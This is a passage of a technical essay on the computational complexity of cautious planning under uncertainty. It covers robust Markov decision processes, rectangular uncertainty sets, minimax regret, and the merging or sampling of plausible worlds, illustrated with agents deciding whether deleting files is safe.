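The agent also needs one plan that works for every member of its set. Suppose an agent starts a program that reads a temporary folder on a repeating cycle of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 minutes. The agent doesn't know which, and deleting the folder is safe only in the last minute of a cycle. If it knew the length, it would wait at most 12 minutes. Because it doesn't, it has to wait for a minute that ends the cycle in all six worlds. That takes 30,029 minutes, or almost 21 days, even though the six worlds have only 41 states between them. Checking the program's settings would cut the wait to minutes, so a check can save computation as well as reward.

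An averaging agent has to distinguish a 10% chance that the folder is in use from an 11% chance, so it has infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are only two states.

| Task | Difficulty | Agent that faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most likely world in a Bayesian network | NP-hard | Most-likely-world agent |
| Plan in one known world with a visible state | P | Most-likely-world agent, once it has picked a world |
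| Without observations, find one sequence of actions that takes every start state to the goal | PSPACE-complete | Plausible-set agent that can't check |
| Plan in a POMDP for no more steps than there are states | PSPACE-complete | Averaging agent |
| Plan in a POMDP with no time limit | Undecidable | Averaging agent |
| In a POMDP, reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state | EXPTIME-complete | Plausible-set agent |
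| Find one memoryless policy with the best worst case over a finite list of worlds | NP-hard, even approximately | Maximin agent |

Picking the most likely world is easy from a list of worlds and their probabilities, but a Bayesian network only states how each variable depends on a few others. Suppose a hundred switches are each on or off with equal probability, and an alarm stays silent only if a long list of conditions holds, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 11 is on". If the alarm is silent, every setting that meets all the conditions is equally likely and every other setting is impossible. To find a most likely world, the agent has to find a setting that meets all the conditions, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding a most likely world in a Bayesian network is NP-hard.

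A plausible-set agent has to solve the same puzzle to find even one member of its set. An averaging agent has to work out the share of permitted settings in which an action does harm. That means counting settings, which is probably even harder than finding one.

Once the most-likely-world agent has chosen its world, planning takes little computation if the agent can see the state. The standard method, described in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026), turns the problem into a list of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

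The result for planning without observations follows from work on simple machines by Dexter Kozen in 1977. The problem is hard largely because some plans have to be very long, like the wait of 30,029 minutes. If the designer allows only short plans, the problem is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed plan by running it from each start state.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the result for short POMDPs in 1987. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that when the agent has no time limit, no program can always determine whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. An agent can often settle for an approximation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each counts for 1% less than the one before, rewards after step 459 add less than 1 point to a possible total of 100, so the agent can ignore them. A limit on the probability of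 ever doing harm doesn't discount later harm, so the agent can't ignore the distant future in the same way.

Requiring certainty makes the long-run question decidable. As with Junges and colleagues' shields, only the set of possible states matters when the permitted risk is zero. There are finitely many such sets, so a computer can check them all in exponential time. Junges and colleagues describe the task as EXPTIME-hard, which means every method needs exponential time in the worst case. The plausible-set agent's question is therefore easier in principle than the averaging agent's exact question over an unlimited time, but answering it can still take far too long for a large system.

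### Planning for the worst case, one state at a time

The agent in a robust Markov decision process always sees the current state but knows only a set of possible transition probabilities. It looks for the policy whose worst-case expected reward over that set is highest. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy's true expected reward has at least a 95% chance of being no lower than the calculated worst case (from an exercise in Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

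For each state and action, the agent has a set of candidate *rows*, where a row lists the probabilities of the possible next states. The worst-case Bellman equation for the value v of a state s is

v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)v(s′)].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a, γ is the discount factor, P(s, a) is the set of candidate rows, and s′ is the next state. For each action, the agent finds the row with the lowest average next value. It then picks the action whose worst row gives the highest value.

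Suppose a server's disk is nearly full. At the next step, the server will be either running, which is worth 50, or down, which is worth 0. The agent can clear the cache, which earns 1 point, or wait, which earns nothing. The risk of waiting is known, but two logs differ on how often the server stays up after the cache is cleared. The calculation below uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

| Action | Running | Down | Average next value | Reward plus 0.9 times that |
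|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache, first log | 0.95 | 0.05 | 47.5 | 43.75 |
| Clear the cache, second log | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40 | 37 |
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.10 | 45 | 40.5 |

An agent that trusted only the first log would clear the cache. The worst-case agent compares 37 for clearing with 40.5 for waiting, so it waits and gives the state a value of 40.5. This update is called a backup. The agent starts with rough values and backs up every state in each round. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls to 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds.

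The equation takes a separate minimum over the candidate rows for each state and action. This is correct under *rectangular uncertainty*, where the set contains every combination of those rows. One world in the set then has the worst row for every state and action, and the calculated value is the policy's value in that world.

Without rectangularity, there may be no such world. Suppose a drone has to fly through two gaps, and the wind blows from the north or from the south for the whole flight. In a north wind, the drone gets through the first gap with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. In a south wind, these probabilities are reversed. The drone succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in either world. But the Bellman equation takes the lower probability at each gap and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if the wind blew from the south at the first gap and from the north at the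 second.

The result is still a valid lower limit, so the error is on the side of caution, but it can lead to a bad choice. If a detour had a success rate of 0.4 in any wind, the agent would take it, even though the direct route is better in both worlds.

### What rectangularity makes easy

Pérez proves that if uncertainty is separate for each state and action, a computer can find the worst case of a given policy in polynomial time, provided the designer describes the candidate rows by linear inequalities, as is usual in practice. Some best policy is memoryless (it depends only on the current state) and needs no randomness. Finding a policy that meets a target is therefore in NP, because a computer can check a proposed policy by finding its worst case. For any fixed discount factor, a standard method finds the best policy in polynomial time.

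No one knows whether a polynomial-time method exists when the discount factor can vary. Pérez shows that such a method would also solve parity games, a kind of two-player game on a graph, in polynomial time. Researchers have long tried and failed to find out whether that is possible.

A weaker form of rectangularity keeps the uncertainty in each state separate but lets the actions in one state share it. The best policy may then have to randomize between actions. In an example from Grand-Clément with two states and two actions, it picks the first action with probability √3 − 1, an irrational number of about 0.73. Pérez shows that the target question is in PSPACE under this form of rectangularity. An agent that accepts a small error can still plan efficiently.

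Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only these two forms let a state-by-state calculation find the worst case whatever the rewards are.

### What is hard without it

For a general set of worlds, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof uses an agent that moves between n towns, has no choices to make, and earns 1 point each time it is in its home town. Roads limit its possible moves, and for each town, the probabilities of moving there from all the towns must add up to 1. Because of this last condition, the probabilities of leaving different towns can't be chosen independently, so the set isn't rectangular.

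In the worst world, the agent stays away from home for as long as possible. It returns after at most n steps on average, so its total reward can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The reward reaches this bound only if some tour visits every town exactly once before returning home. Computing the exact worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

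With a finite list of complete worlds, the agent can easily find a policy's worst case by evaluating the policy in each world, but choosing a policy is hard. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a memoryless policy close to the best can be NP-hard.

They also show that a popular shortcut can fail with only two worlds. The method starts with some policy and repeatedly makes a small change that lowers its worst-case cost. Earlier papers had claimed that it always gets close to the best policy. In Kitamura and colleagues' example, it stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 because every small change raises that cost, even though another policy has a cost of 0.1.

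Requiring a policy to be memoryless is also a serious restriction when the agent could learn which world is true. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but which is which depends on which of two worlds is true. The best memoryless policy chooses at random every time and guarantees a total of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy with memory guarantees 4.29, because it chooses at random once, sees what happens and gets every later choice right.

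### Sets built from shared factors

Some designers make each row a fixed mixture of a few shared factors, so that only the factors are uncertain. Researchers call such sets *r-rectangular*, where r is the number of factors. Earlier papers showed that these sets are tractable, assuming the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Grand-Clément has now proved that without this assumption, finding a policy's worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. He credits ChatGPT with helping to find the proof, which is short enough to follow with an example.

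Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, and it enters room 1 next with the same unknown probability p wherever it is now. It earns 1 point when it stays in the same room and nothing when it changes rooms. After the first move, the probability of staying is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is never below 1/2. But the state-by-state calculation uses p = 0 when the robot is in room 1 and p = 1 when it is in room 2. The robot then changes rooms every time and earns nothing, which can't happen for any single p.

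Now suppose there are many rooms, and the robot earns 0 points for moving between two rooms joined by a door and 1 point otherwise. The worst probabilities spread the robot's time evenly over the largest group of rooms in which every pair is joined by a door. If that group has k rooms, the robot stays where it is 1/k of the time, so it earns 1/k points per step on average. Calculating the worst case therefore gives the size of that group, which is NP-hard to find.

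If the reward doesn't depend on the next room, the conflict disappears. The worst p is then the one that leads to the lowest average future value. This p is the same from every room, so the Bellman equation is valid again.

The drawback of this case is that shared factors don't make the agent less cautious. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the factor-based set gives every memoryless policy the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set containing it. The factors may describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't change which policy the agent prefers.

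### Why regret is harder than the worst payoff

Minimax regret avoided some of maximin's excessive caution in the folder example, but it is harder to compute. Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the single memoryless policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard and coNP-hard, even when each state and action has separate uncertainty. Checking whether a given policy's regret stays below a limit is also coNP-hard. All the regret problems they study are in PSPACE.

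To find a policy's worst payoff, the agent needs a world that is bad for that policy, but to find its largest regret, the agent needs a world that is also good for some rival policy. If both policies rely on the same uncertain transition, the agent must use the same value of it for both, so it can no longer choose the worst transition probabilities for each state separately. Engelen and colleagues show that comparing two policies is easy if the policies share no uncertain transition.

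The largest regret can also lie between the extremes. In their small example, an unknown probability x lies between 0 and 1, and one policy beats another by

x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

The difference is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1 but reaches about 0.072 near x = 0.54, so a program that tested only the two extreme worlds would find no regret.

### What rectangularity costs in caution

A designer can always make a set rectangular by adding every missing combination of rows. For the drone, this adds worlds in which the wind is bad at both gaps. As the number of uncertain quantities grows, the added worlds soon outnumber the original ones.

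*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a ball inside a cube. The ball limits the combined size of the errors, while the cube limits each error separately. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its cube. Most of the cube's volume is near its corners, where many errors are large at once, and Kumar and colleagues consider such worlds very unlikely.

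Comparing volumes somewhat overstates the problem, because a worst-case agent chooses based on the most harmful world, not the number of worlds. With n uncertain quantities, a corner of the cube is √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 3 times as far for ten quantities and 10 times for a hundred. Whether the added distance matters depends on how much the agent's reward changes in that direction.

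Kumar and colleagues developed a method that works with the ball directly and report that it beats brute-force search. They argue that the usual proof of NP-hardness doesn't apply to such sets. That removes one reason to expect the problem to be hard, though it may still be hard for other reasons.

Adding worlds can also make learning useless. In the example with two actions, the agent could guarantee 4.29 by trying one action and remembering the result. If the designer adds every world between the original two, the first action's probability of reward can be anything from 0 to 1, and the second action's is one minus that. The set then includes a world where each action has a probability of one half, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, however much it remembers.

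This is a general feature of rectangular sets that include all such mixtures. Grand-Clément proves that some memoryless policy has the best worst case for these sets. The agent calculates that it gains nothing from finding out which transition probabilities are correct, so it has no reason to check. A designer who wants the agent to check has to keep the list of separate worlds, use regret, or add the checks by some other rule.

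### Merging worlds

Akewar and Ranjan's system merges worlds in which the same actions are safe, which can leave very few cases to check. With three actions, each either safe or unsafe, there are at most 2³ = 8 classes of worlds, even if the agent started with a million. The agent then needs at most 24 look-ups, one for each action in each class.

The agent still has to sort the worlds into classes, which takes three million look-ups for a million worlds unless it can handle whole groups at once. If it needs to find the certified actions only once, it can skip the classes and go through the worlds, crossing out every action that is unsafe in any of them. Classes are more useful when the agent compares possible checks. With eight classes, three actions, and five checks that each have two possible results, scoring the checks takes about 8 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 240 steps.

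Merging worlds that have the same verdicts is harmless for certification but can discard information the agent needs for other purposes. Suppose a folder belongs to Ana in one world and to Ben in another, and deleting it is wrong in both. The verdicts are the same, but an ownership check would give different results, so the agent has to remember both possible results for the merged class. Two worlds can also have the same verdicts now but different ones after the next action. An agent that plans ahead therefore has to include later actions in the verdicts, and the maximum number of classes doubles with each action added, reaching about a million with twenty actions.

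### Enlarging the set and sampling from it

An agent can also replace a complicated set of plausible worlds with a larger, simpler one. The guarantee still holds, because the larger set contains every world in the original.

Saving memory by recording beliefs less precisely makes an agent more cautious. Suppose an agent knows from a log that at most one of two backups is damaged. There are three possible worlds, and at least one backup is good in each, so the agent can safely wipe the original files. If it records only that each backup may be damaged, its set gains a fourth world in which both are damaged, so wiping the original files is no longer a certified action.

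An agent that runs out of time before using all its evidence keeps some worlds it could have ruled out, which makes it more cautious but not less safe. If it runs out of time before checking all its worlds, an action it hasn't rejected may still be unsafe in a world it hasn't checked, so it should treat that action as uncertified.

Sampling saves work by checking only some of the worlds, and it can lose the guarantee. Suppose an agent draws worlds at random according to their probabilities, and an action is harmful only in a world with weight w. The chance that N independent draws all miss that world is

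(1 − w)ᴺ.

| Weight of the harmful world | Draws | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 299 | just under 5% |
| 0.001 | 299 | 74% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | just under 5% |

The agent is more likely to miss a harmful world when it searches through many actions, as with any safety check that makes mistakes. If ten actions are each harmful in a different world of weight 0.01, the agent needs about 528 draws to bring the chance of missing at least one of those worlds below 5%, compared with 299 for a single such world.

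The agent blocks an action if it draws even one world where the action is harmful, so the chance that a draw blocks the action is the total weight of all such worlds. After 299 draws without harm, the agent can be 95% confident that this total is below 1%. This test is similar to an averaging agent's limit on the probability of harm, and it relies on the same probabilities. If the agent gives the shared-folder world a weight of 0.0001 when it should be 0.1, 299 draws will miss that world 97% of the time.
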